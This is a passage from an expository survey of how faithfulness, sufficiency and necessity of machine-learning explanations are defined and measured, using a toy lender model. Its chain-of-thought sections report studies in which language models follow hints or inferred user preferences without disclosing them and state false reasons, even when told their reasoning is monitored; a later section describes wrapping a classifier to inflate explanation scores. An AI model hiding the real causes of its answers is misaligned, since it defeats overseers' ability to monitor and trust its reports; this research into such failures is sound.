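Each attribution scores best on one metric. The first attribution gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, which is all that infidelity tests here, so it misses the joint effect of features 3 and 4. The reversal does not depend on an unusual model, since adding a feature never lowers the score. Dividing everything by 20 turns the scores into probabilities and leaves the rankings unchanged.

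### One requirement, rival concepts or noise

When the metrics conflict, a developer needs to know why. They might be noisy measurements of one quantity, in which case better measurement or an average would help. Their inventors might instead mean different things by "faithful", and then someone has to argue about the concept. Shanklin and colleagues defend another reading, which they apply to the notices that US lenders send to people they refuse. On this reading, all eight metrics share one incompletely specified requirement, that an explanation's claims about the model's behaviour must be correct. The requirement leaves open what those claims are, which alternatives they cover and how strictly they must hold, and these have to be decided according to how the explanation will be used.

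Shanklin and colleagues have a strong case that the disagreement between metrics isn't noise. Every number in the table above is exact, with nothing sampled or estimated, and the metrics still disagree. Averaging the three columns wouldn't give a better estimate of anything. Noise does occur elsewhere, for example when two testers approximate an agreed set of comparisons in different ways. Shanklin and colleagues also concede that variation from the choice of baseline may or may not count as noise, depending on the setting.

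Their case against rival concepts is weaker. They point out that all eight metrics evaluate an explanation using the same kind of evidence, the model's scores at x and at the altered inputs. But their conditions admit only metrics that do this, so the agreement among the eight is partly a result of how they chose the metrics. They set aside ROAR, for instance, which removes features and then retrains the model. They also mention, as a possible rival concept, the view that an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it.

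Their other argument, which doesn't depend on that choice, is that accuracy requires a definite claim, and attributions and rationales don't supply one, so a demand for accuracy alone is incomplete. This seems right, and the example of the lender's applicant illustrates it without using a metric. But the argument can't show that there is only one such demand. Shanklin and colleagues claim their conclusion only for metrics of the kind they studied, and a rival concept exists outside that range.

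### Matching the inner computation

A stricter view of faithfulness requires an explanation to match the model's inner computation as well as its behaviour. If the lender's software adds up points, the and-or rule is a false account of its steps, even though it predicts every decision.

A well-known axiom for attributions, *implementation invariance*, seems to conflict with this kind of faithfulness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed it in 2017, and it requires that two models with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Software that adds points and software that follows the and-or rule must then get identical attributions, even though true descriptions of their steps would differ. Methods that only query the model, such as LIME, satisfy the axiom if they use the same altered copies of the input and the same settings for both models, because both programs return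 the same outputs.

The two norms are compatible as long as we keep claims about the function separate from claims about a program's steps. An attribution of how the output depends on the input describes the function, which both programs share, while a list of steps describes only one program. The norms conflict when someone presents the attribution as an account of the steps.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers often conflate the two. Papers call a method unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of models that make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report the assumption without defending it, and the lender's two programs are a counterexample to it.

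In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues devised an early test of whether heatmaps depend on the trained network at all. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. Plain gradients passed, but Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that draws sharp outlines of objects, changed little when the layers nearest the output were randomized. Passing the test doesn't prove much about the network's inner computation, because random weights also change the outputs, so a method that only queries outputs can pass without access to any step of that computation.

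Tests of *circuits* come closer. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe does a particular job. To test this, they interfere with the network as it runs. They may switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. Or they may use *activation patching*, which copies internal values from the run on one input into the run on another, and see whether the output changes to match the first run's.

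In the lender example, a test of this kind distinguishes the two programs. To test the claim that the software works out and stores an answer to "savings or a guarantor?" before it decides, one can run it on applicant (1,0,0), whom it refuses, and overwrite the stored answer with the one from (1,1,1). If the claim is true, the refusal turns into an approval. If the software instead keeps a running total of points, there is no such answer to overwrite. But the problem of choosing a baseline arises again inside the network, because switching off part of it requires putting other values in its place, and the result may depend on which values are used.

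Knowing more about a model's internals may not help anyone predict what it will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) treat an explanation purely as a claim about behaviour and test it by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, which supports the explanation that the original names had caused it.

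Karvonen and colleagues collected many such edits and asked another AI model to predict which ones would change the behaviour. The predictor was no more accurate with any of three tools that describe a network's internal activity than when it read the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But one of them describes activity in sentences, and its descriptions included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. The study excluded patching and other interventions because these could simply reproduce the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. The result therefore counts against predicting behaviour by reading a network's activity, but it doesn't show how well interventions would do.

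Some writers conclude that full faithfulness is out of reach. Schuster and Boge hold that the most faithful explanation is ultimately a complete description of the model, which nobody could understand. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead, because any explanation loses information and so must depart from the model on some inputs. Their argument holds for explanations meant to cover every input, but not for narrower ones, such as the lender's true statement that it would have refused the applicant without the income. An explanation that loses information is incomplete, but it is false only if it is presented as covering more than it does.

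### The reasons that language models state

The difference between omission and falsehood matters most for language models, which can write explanations of their own. Many produce a *chain of thought*, a text that works through a question before the final answer. People read it to find out why the model answered as it did. Nobody knows all the real causes of an answer, so researchers introduce one themselves and check whether the text cites it.

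Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. A second model judged whether the first model's text described the hint's influence, and just repeating the hint didn't count. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, described the influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Reasoning models from Qwen and Google reached 47% and 68%.

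Models acknowledged less obvious hints less often. When small black squares marked the suggested answer, the three reasoning models acknowledged them in 17% to 35% of cases. When the user only objected, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model gave the objection as its reason for switching. Models change their answers for no apparent reason 1% to 5% of the time, while the hints produced switches in roughly 10% to 30% of cases. So some of the texts that don't mention the hint may omit it because it had no effect.

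Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the gap between the two kinds of model. Developers usually train ordinary models on ratings of the whole text, whereas DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from whether its final answers were right. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses, it gave higher ratings to the ones that hid the hint. They note that this evidence is indirect because they had no access to the rating models developers use.

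Newer models vary just as widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve open-weight models and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But these rates depend heavily on the classifier used to measure them. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applies three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer.

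| Classifier | Texts that it counts as faithful |
|---|---|
| A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same search, with a panel of three language models for the remaining texts | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, which judges whether the text treats the hint as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The gap is widest for *sycophancy* hints, in which a person suggests the answer. The search with the panel counts 97.3% of these texts as faithful, and Claude counts 53.9%. In 883 cases only the search with the panel found the text faithful, and in 2 cases only Claude did. The rankings also change, and Qwen3.5-27B is first of the twelve by one method and seventh by the other. According to Young, the classifiers disagree because they test for different things, since a text can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues studied other kinds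 of explanation, but their point also applies here. The rates disagree largely because nobody has specified what the text has to claim.

It also matters which text people read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search on 10,506 cases and found the hint in the chain of thought but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of them. The answer mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases, so someone who reads only the answer will usually miss it.

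In ordinary use, an influence on a model's answer may not appear in the question. A model that works with other software may learn a user's politics from emails or browsing history. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) placed such cues either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it. Among answers that followed the preference, they measured how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

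All fifteen models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. All fifteen also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

Answers matched the cued preference only 43% to 58% of the time, which complicates the interpretation. Every scenario comes in two versions with opposite preferences, so a model that took sides but ignored the cue would match it in about half of the cases, and an explanation that didn't mention the cue would then be accurate. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. Still, their rates don't separate the answers that a cue produced from those that happen to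 agree with it.

All these tests count a text that omits the hint as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a text may be merely incomplete. They sampled many texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. For one small Gemma model and the professor hint, the chance rose to nearly 90% with sixteen texts. For black squares, and for hints in the formatting code around the question, extra texts made little difference to the small models they tested. But a user reads only one text, so a mention of the hint in some other sample doesn't help them.

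They also asked whether the text does any work or just decorates an answer that the model has already reached. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the plain question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c and c_h be the texts that the model writes for each. The hint's effect then has a direct part and a part that runs through the text:

direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)].

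To measure the indirect effect, Zaman and Srivastava give the model the question without the hint, together with the text it wrote under the hint's influence. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the text must carry that influence. With the professor hint, this happened on all three sets of questions and with all three small models they tested, even though the texts didn't acknowledge the hint. Their automatic judge was poor at identifying mentions of the hint, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated some of their other tests on texts with no hint words, and those findings held up.

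So the texts are often part of how the model reaches its answer, but the reasons they give may be false. Chua and Evans give an example in which a professor's hint wrongly identifies the Hohokam as the "temple-mound builders". The model correctly chose the Mississippian culture without the hint. One response to the hinted question states that the Hohokam "is associated with the temple-mound builders" and does not mention the professor. Such a text can raise the probability of the hinted answer because it makes a good case for it. It would pass Zaman and Srivastava's test for an indirect effect, but it would mislead anyone reading it to find out why the model chose that answer.

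## Sufficiency as what is enough to fix the output

A lender who tells the applicant (1,1,1), "We approved you because of your income and your savings", seems to mean that these two facts were enough and the guarantor wasn't needed. This claim of *sufficiency* is true if fixing the named features keeps the output the same, but it leaves open which values the other features may take. They might take any value, values drawn from some population, or one standard value that stands for "missing". A rationale can be sufficient on one of these readings and not on another.

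### Three definitions

The logical version is the strictest. Let S be a set of features, and let (x_S; z) be the input that takes its values on S from the applicant x and its other values from z. Then S is sufficient if

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z.

A *minimal sufficient reason* is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. It is the same as a prime implicant in logic and an "abductive explanation" in much of the recent literature, as *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) notes. The applicant (1,1,1) has two. Income and savings are enough because f approves anyone with both, and income and a guarantor are enough for the same reason.

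The probabilistic version tolerates exceptions. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the probability that a condition c is sufficient for an output y as

PS(c, y) = P(f(z) = y | c(z) = 1).

Here c(z) is 1 if the input z meets the condition, such as having adequate income, and z comes from a probability distribution called the *context*. If all eight applicants are equally likely, adequate income has a PS of 3/4, because f approves three of the four applicants who have it.

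The retention test looks at a single altered input. DeYoung and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as part of ERASER, a benchmark for rationales in language processing. Shanklin and colleagues write it as

SUFF(R; s, x) = s(x) − s(x^R),

where s is the probability of the predicted class and x^R is the text with everything except the rationale R deleted. A small fall is good. For the lender, the output of f can serve as the score, and zeros can replace the deleted features.

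| Features of (1,1,1) held fixed | Logically sufficient? | PS for approval, all applicants equally likely | Fall in score, zeros as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 3/8 | 1 |
| Income | No | 3/4 | 1 |
| Savings alone, or a guarantor alone | No | 1/2 | 1 |
| Savings and a guarantor | No | 1/2 | 1 |
| Income and savings | Yes, and minimal | 1 | 0 |
| Income and a guarantor | Yes, and minimal | 1 | 0 |
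| All three | Yes, but not minimal | 1 | 0 |

When the output is a plain yes or no, a logically sufficient set passes the other two tests whatever the context or baseline, but the converse fails. Suppose the baseline is a customer with savings but no income or guarantor, (0,1,0). Keeping only the applicant's income now gives (1,1,0), whom f approves, so income alone passes the retention test though it is not logically sufficient. The problem is worse for refusals because f refuses the all-zeros baseline, so the empty rationale gets a perfect score for everyone whom f refuses.

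The PS depends on the context in the same way. If 90% of applicants have savings and 50% have a guarantor, independently of each other and of income, then income alone has a PS of 0.95.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, recommend the strict version for safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may matter. They think a fixed baseline makes sense when the model already has a value for "missing", such as the mask token that some language models learn in training.

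### Preferences among sufficient sets

Several sets may be sufficient for the same output, so someone has to choose which to report. Watson and colleagues, who first presented their approach at a conference in 2021, argue that the person asking for the explanation should choose. They put everything an explanation depends on into a *basis*, ⟨f, D, C, ⪯⟩, and illustrate it with the example of Anne, who was refused a bank loan.

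- *f* is the model, with a yes-or-no output. They defend this restriction on the ground that Anne wants to know why her credit score is below 700, say, and not why it has its exact value.
- *D* is the context. Anne may compare herself with one similar applicant who succeeded, with all successful applicants, or with those of her own age and income.
- *C* is the set of *factors*, which are yes-or-no tests on an input. A factor can involve facts that the model doesn't record, such as race.
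- *⪯* is Anne's order of preference among factors. She has just started a new job, so she would rather build up savings than leave to get a degree.

Given a threshold τ, a factor is *τ-minimal* if its PS is at least τ and no factor that the user strictly prefers also reaches τ. In the earlier example of (1,1,1), if all applicants are equally likely and the user prefers any set to a larger set containing it, the τ-minimal factors at τ = 1 are two pairs, income with savings and income with a guarantor. At τ = 0.7, only income by itself is τ-minimal. At τ = 0.5, each of the three features is τ-minimal by itself. If the user also prefers hearing about savings to a guarantor, only the pair of income and savings remains at τ = 1.

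Strictly, the framework requires the preference order to rank every pair of factors. The subset order that Watson and colleagues use in some of their experiments can't rank savings against a guarantor, but the definition of τ-minimality still works.

Their algorithm, LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), has three steps.

1. *Estimate.* For every factor in C, it samples inputs from the context and computes the share of those meeting the factor that get the output y.
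2. *Select.* It sorts the factors by preference and keeps the τ-minimal ones.
3. *Measure coverage.* It reports what share of the cases with output y the selected factors cover, which is Watson and colleagues' measure of necessity.

Watson and colleagues prove two theorems about LENS. Given the exact PS of every factor, LENS returns all the τ-minimal factors and nothing else. LENS checks every factor, so it could err only by using a wrong PS or missing a preferred factor, and the assumptions exclude both. When LENS estimates the PS from samples, no method with the same rate of false positives finds more τ-minimal factors. The second theorem relies on the known optimality of the binomial test, which is used to decide whether an observed proportion is high enough to conclude that the true one reaches τ.

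The second theorem is convincing about sufficiency but less so about minimality. If an unlucky sample causes the test to miss a preferred factor that does reach τ, LENS may wrongly report a less preferred factor as minimal, so a missed detection can cause a false positive.

The first theorem is only useful if an exhaustive search is feasible. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and with the 200 features of the hospital model there are more than 10⁶⁰. Watson and colleagues reply that this is the worst case, and that a preference for small sets lets the search discard many candidates early. They add that people can hold only about seven items in mind, so an explanation with dozens of conditions might not help anyone even if it were easy to compute. They suggest grouping raw features into larger units, and in one experiment they reduced emails to ten parts, such as the sender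 and the subject line. This is a fair answer for loans and emails, but they concede that LENS needs a lot of preprocessing for images.

### Anchors as a sufficiency score

One argument for the framework is that it covers existing methods such as Anchors, which the creators of LIME published in 2018. Anchors explains an output with an if-then rule, such as "if the applicant has income and savings, approve". The rule's *precision* is the probability that an altered input satisfying the rule gets the same output as the original. Among rules whose precision reaches a threshold, Anchors searches for one with high *coverage*, meaning it applies to a large share of inputs.

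Watson and colleagues prove that the precision of an Anchors rule is a probability of sufficiency (PS). Let c(z) be 1 exactly when the input z satisfies the rule, and let the context be the distribution Anchors uses to alter the input. Sampling only inputs that satisfy the rule is equivalent to sampling freely and discarding the rest, so the precision equals the PS. They also prove a similar result for the quantity from which Shapley values are built.

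A comparison of Anchors and LENS used the German credit dataset, a standard collection of loan applicants, and a classifier made of many randomized decision trees. Each method explained 100 of the classifier's outputs with a threshold of 0.9. Anchors returned a rule below the threshold in 14% of cases, and LENS in none. This is now a historical result, and it was never very surprising, because LENS returns only factors that have reached the threshold in a full search, while Anchors at its default setting allows a 10% chance of falling short.

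In a text example from the same work, a neural network classified the garbled film review "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Anchors returned six of the seven words as the explanation. LENS found that either "choose" or "even" alone was enough. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Anchors altered the other words at random, while LENS replaced them with a token for unknown words.

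### Minimal is not the same as smallest

Sufficiency alone is too weak a norm, because the whole input always satisfies it. For example, "We approved you because of everything in your file" is true but useless. The usual remedy is to require minimality as well. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A sufficient set is *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of it is sufficient, and *cardinally minimal* if no sufficient set has fewer features.

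A subset-minimal set can differ from the smallest one, as it does for the applicant (0,0,0), who has no income, savings or guarantor. The lack of an income is enough for a refusal, and so is the lack of both savings and a guarantor. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only the first is the smallest.

Most methods for neural networks look for a subset-minimal set by deletion. They start with all the features and go through them one by one, dropping a feature whenever the rest remain sufficient. For (0,0,0), an algorithm that tries to drop income first ends with savings and guarantor, while one that tries to drop savings first ends with income. So the reason an applicant is given for being refused may depend on the order of the columns in a database.

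Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that two features may be individually irrelevant but jointly critical, so we can't drop several features at once just because each is harmless to drop alone. For (1,1,1), f still approves if only savings or only the guarantor changes, but it may not if both change.

Even one-by-one deletion can fail when sufficiency is probabilistic. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats logical sufficiency as the special case in which the required probability is 1. Below 1, fixing more features can make the output less likely. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), with all inputs equally likely, the chance of refusal is 5/8 when nothing is fixed. Fixing the applicant's income lowers it to 1/4, because income counts in the applicant's favour.

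Now suppose we require a probability of 0.7 and try to delete savings, then the guarantor, then income. Deleting savings leaves a probability of 1/2, so savings must stay, and the same is true of the guarantor. Deleting income leaves savings and the guarantor, with a probability of 1. The algorithm stops there, although the lack of savings alone would have been enough, with a probability of 3/4. This can't happen in the logical version, because any set that contains a sufficient set is sufficient too.

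Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the difficulty disappears if we average over all inputs instead of explaining one. For the lender, the average probability of keeping the output rises from 0.53 with nothing fixed to 0.81 with income fixed, and fixing more features never lowers it, so deletion works again. But the features found this way are the ones that settle the lender's decisions in general, and an applicant usually wants to know about one decision.

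### What a guarantee costs

For the lender, we can check sufficiency by reading a table. An image classifier has too many inputs for that, so researchers use *verifiers*, programs that either prove that no permitted change alters the output or find one that does. Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so every known exact method may take exponential time in the worst case, and finding a good set takes many such checks. The results below come from Bassan, Huang and Katz, from Bassan, Eliav and Gur, and from *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025).

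| Explanation sought | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A subset-minimal set, logical | Polynomial time | One verifier query per feature |
| The smallest set, logical | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| A subset-minimal set, probabilistic | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The smallest set, probabilistic | No polynomial method unless P = NP | NP^PP-hard |

Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ and NP^PP contain problems well beyond NP. So even a perfect verifier wouldn't make the smallest logical set tractable to find, because the number of queries can grow exponentially. The entries for decision trees are perhaps more surprising, since people usually think trees need no explaining.

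For linear models, finding the smallest logically sufficient set is easy, as the lender's threshold rule shows. The applicant (1,1,1) scores 0.6 and needs 0.5 for approval, so the score can fall by 0.1 without changing the decision. Letting income vary could lower the score by 0.4, while letting savings or the guarantor vary could lower it by 0.1 each. We start by freeing the features that could lower the score least, and stop before the total possible drop exceeds 0.1. This frees either savings or the guarantor, and the two features still fixed form a smallest sufficient set.

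Much work on neural networks makes the problem easier by letting the other features vary only a little. A set of pixels then counts as sufficient if no small change to the remaining pixels alters the classification. This is weaker than requiring the classification to stay the same whatever values the remaining pixels take. If we let at most one of the lender's facts change, income alone is sufficient for (1,1,1), although f refuses (1,0,0). If the permitted changes are so small that none of them alters the output, the empty set is sufficient.

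Even so, the computation is slow. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed it up by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose error bounds always contain the original network's outputs. Any set sufficient for the small network is then provably sufficient for the original. If the check on the small network fails only because the bounds are too loose, the algorithm splits some merged neurons and repeats the check. The method cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from about six and a half hours to under three hours for traffic signs.

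They also checked the sets that Anchors produced for 100 images from each of three datasets. Only 25% of the sets were sufficient for the digits, 17% for the traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Anchors took about a second or less per image. It is meant only to find sets that fix the output with high probability, so it may have met its own target even though most of these sets were not sufficient.

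On larger networks the verifier often runs out of time before it can prove a pixel harmless, and the deletion method then has to keep that pixel in the explanation. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, allowed 60 seconds per query. The standard method took between about 45 minutes and more than seven hours per image, depending on the network and the dataset. On a network with about 25,000 units, its explanations for ten handwritten digits contained an average of 248 of the 784 pixels, all kept because of time-outs. These explanations are sufficient, but they haven't been shown to be close to minimal.

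Their remedy is to stop treating a pixel as relevant just because the verifier could not prove it harmless. The algorithm puts these unresolved pixels in a separate category and leaves them free to vary in later queries, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the output. The explanations grew slightly, to 255 pixels on average, but for 160 of these the algorithm had found an altered image that the network classified differently. The time fell to about ten minutes. A reader can at least see which pixels the algorithm has evidence about and which ones the verifier could not resolve.

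Another approach is to restrict the model, for example to a *neural additive model*, which applies a separate small network to each feature and adds up the results. Refaeli and colleagues report that finding the smallest sufficient set for such a model takes a number of queries proportional to the number of features, for much the same reason as with the lender's threshold rule. They prove that the problem becomes as hard as for networks in general if the small networks may combine even a fixed, limited number of features.

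To get around this, they propose *strong sufficiency*, a test in which each part of the model can use different values for the free features. Suppose a model adds two parts and approves if the total is at least zero. The parts contribute −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 is 1. The total is 1 either way, so x2 is irrelevant and the other features are sufficient. Under strong sufficiency, x2 can be 0 in the first part and 1 in the second, which gives a total of −4, so the set of other features fails the test. Any set that passes is sufficient, but it may include features that could be dropped. The advantage is that the number of rounds of verifier queries grows only linearly.

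Boumazouza and colleagues also give up exact minimality for speed. They use bounds on the network's outputs to free many pixels at once, which let them produce the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. The resulting pixel sets are provably sufficient, but minimal only relative to the bounds.

### Irrelevant features in a sufficient set

Even a perfect verifier would not answer a philosophical objection. In 1971 the philosopher Wesley Salmon described a man who explains why he hasn't become pregnant by pointing out that he takes his wife's birth-control pills. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the facts he cites guarantee the outcome, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Salmon was arguing against the view that explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. His example works equally well against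 the view that explaining an output means finding features that guarantee it.

Requiring sufficient reasons to be minimal does not fully answer Salmon's example. It rules out "a man who takes the pills", because being a man is enough. But if a model predicts pregnancy only for women who don't take the pills, taking the pills is also enough for a prediction of no pregnancy. "Takes the pills" is then a minimal sufficient reason by itself, and as small as "is a man". The refused applicant (0,0,0) is in the same position. "You had neither savings nor a guarantor" is a minimal sufficient reason for the refusal, but if the applicant finds a guarantor, the lender will refuse again for lack of an income.

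These reasons are true of the model, since f does refuse everyone who has neither savings nor a guarantor, and sufficiency requires no more than that. But they can mislead an applicant who takes them to be what made the difference.

Probabilistic sufficiency allows a worse kind of irrelevant feature. The lender's fourth fact, whether the applicant has a job, matches income in every record, but f ignores it. In a context drawn from those records, "has a job and savings" has a PS of 1. It is also subset-minimal, because neither a job nor savings alone guarantees approval. So minimality removes features that the set doesn't need to guarantee the output, but it can't remove one that substitutes for the feature the model uses.

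A reviewer worried that LENS might return explanations that make no sense. Watson and colleagues replied that unexplanatory factors should get low probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, but that is false here. Their framework allows a better reply, because contexts can come from interventions. If we assign jobs to applicants regardless of income, and half of them have an income, the PS of "has a job and savings" falls to 1/2. The logical version also excludes this reason, as long as it covers combinations that never occur in the records.

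### Inputs that the model never meets

Both remedies require running the model on combinations it may never have been given before. This is harmless for the toy lender, because f is an explicit rule. But a neural network is trained on natural examples, and nobody knows what its output means for a film review with nine in ten words deleted. If the score drops sharply, the rationale may have been insufficient, or the fragment may have been too unlike the training examples.

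Watson and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their network wrongly classified the film review "read book forget movie" as positive, and they wanted to know which words were enough to produce that prediction. Removed words are usually replaced with the token for unknown words, but that token got a positive prediction by itself, so they used the word "plate" instead. The change was sensible, though it makes the explanation depend on how the network happens to treat "plate".

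One way to keep the inputs natural is to draw the free features from the values they usually have alongside the fixed ones. An applicant with a job then always has an income too. But this restores the correlation that made "has a job and savings" look like a reason. When features are strongly correlated, realistic inputs make some features look sufficient only because they correlate with the ones the model uses, while inputs that break the correlation may be unlike anything in the training data. Whoever gives an explanation should at least state which inputs it covers.

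Another way is to make the strange inputs familiar. Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a network to name its own sufficient reason. Alongside its prediction, the network gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features above a threshold form the reason. The network then runs a second time with the other features masked. Training minimizes

L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card.

L_pred penalizes wrong predictions, L_faith penalizes differences between the first and second runs, and L_card penalizes large reasons, since otherwise the network could select the whole input. The masked features can take baseline values, random values or values chosen to change the prediction, corresponding to the three versions of sufficiency. Bassan, Eliav and Gur report concise reasons and accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. But this method produces a new model, so it doesn't help someone who has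 been refused by an existing black box.

### Raising the score without a better explanation

Because the retention test runs the model on fragments, a developer can improve the score by changing only how the model treats fragments. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this deliberately in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They wrapped a classifier in a detector trained to distinguish whole texts, rationales alone, and texts with the rationale removed. The wrapped model classified whole texts as usual, but it returned full confidence in the predicted class for a rationale alone and zero confidence in it for a text without its rationale.

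The predictions and explanations for whole texts stayed essentially the same, but the scores rose sharply. The table gives results for film reviews, where each rationale is the top tenth of the words. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of the retention score, so higher is better in both columns.

| Source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness, before and after | Retention score, before and after |
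|---|---|---|
| Attention weights inside the network | 0.18, 0.89 | −0.11, −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38, 0.82 | −0.01, 0.00 |
| Words chosen at random | 0.01, 0.65 | −0.06, 0.12 |

The retention score had less room to rise because the classifier was already about 86% confident on the rationales alone. If its confidence on the whole text is c, the retention score can't exceed 1 − c and comprehensiveness can't exceed c, so their sum can't exceed 1. The wrapped version of LIME reached that maximum on a set of yes-or-no questions. The most damaging case is the random words, which, with the wrapper, beat every unwrapped method on both scores for film reviews, even though they were chosen without using the model.

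An earlier proposal, EVAL-X, is meant to avoid strange inputs by giving the rationale to a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. Hsia and colleagues show that a rationale can get a top score on EVAL-X by encoding the label, for instance with a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones.

The wrapped classifier is a different model, and the scores describe it accurately, since its output on a fragment does hold steady. But people want to know how the model behaves on whole reviews, which the wrapper doesn't change. Logical sufficiency has the same weakness wherever it covers inputs that never occur in use, because a developer can change the model's outputs on those inputs too. The attack matters less when comparing two rationales for one model that nobody has adapted to the test, but it undermines a developer's claim that a high score shows the explanations are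 good.

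## Necessity, minimality and shares of credit

Having neither savings nor a guarantor is sufficient for f to refuse (0,0,0), but f would still refuse this person if they had both, because they have no income. The reason therefore fails the norm of *necessity*, which requires that the output would not have occurred without the cited features.

### Four measures of necessity

The simplest measure is the *but-for test*. In Mothilal and colleagues' definition, a feature passes if changing its value alone changes the prediction. The test can also be applied to several features changed together. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), income passes. Savings and the guarantor each fail because the applicant needs only one of them, but they pass as a pair.

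*Comprehensiveness* turns this test into a score. It comes from the same benchmark as the retention test, and Shanklin and colleagues write it as

COMP(R; s, x) = s(x) − s(x∖R),

where x∖R is the input without the rationale R. A large fall favours the rationale. Only one altered input counts, so the baseline matters again. With zeros as the baseline, removing savings and the guarantor from (1,1,1) lowers the score by 1. If the baseline is a customer with savings and nothing else, the same removal leaves (1,1,0), whom f approves, and the score doesn't fall at all.

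The other two measures are probabilities over a population. The computer scientist Judea Pearl takes the cases in which a factor c and an outcome y both occur, and asks how often y would have failed to occur if c had been absent:

nec(c, y) = P(no y if c is removed | c and y).

Watson and colleagues instead take all the cases with outcome y and ask how many of them have the factor:

PN(c, y) = P(c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y).

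The table applies all four measures to the lender's approvals, with the eight applicants equally likely.

| Factor | But-for test on (1,1,1) | Comprehensiveness, zeros as baseline | Pearl's measure | Watson and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Passes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Savings alone, or a guarantor alone | Fails | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Savings and a guarantor together | Passes | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

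Two kinds of approved applicant have savings, and only one of the two would lose the loan without them, which gives 1/2. The bottom row shows how far the measures can diverge. Only one of the three kinds of approved applicant has both savings and a guarantor, so the pair covers a third of approvals, but that applicant would lose the loan if both were removed.

### Does a loan require a degree?

Watson and colleagues defend their measure with an imaginary sample of 100 loan applicants. Among the successful ones, people without a college degree outnumber graduates two to one, so a degree scores 1/3, and they conclude that it is largely unnecessary. But the bank refuses four in five of the applicants without a degree, so measuring necessity by the inverse probability, P(refused | no degree), would give 4/5. The two scores differ because the sample contains eight times as many refused non-graduates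 as successful graduates.

Watson and colleagues interpret the 4/5 as showing that lacking a degree is often sufficient for a refusal. They prove that Pearl's measure is also one of sufficiency, because it measures how far a factor's absence suffices for the opposite outcome. In their view, a factor is necessary to the extent that there are few other ways to reach the outcome, and only their own *converse* measure captures this.

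The best reply on Pearl's side is that neither ratio measures what people usually want to know, which is whether a particular successful graduate would have failed without the degree. Watson and colleagues expect Pearl to object that their counts are merely observational, and they answer that the same counts could come from a trial that assigned degrees at random. But random assignment doesn't solve this problem. If a trial gave jobs at random to nine in ten of the lender's applicants, nine in ten of the approved applicants would have a job, because f ignores jobs. The converse measure would then put the necessity of a job at 0.9. Pearl's measure would put it at 0, because deleting the job never changes a decision.

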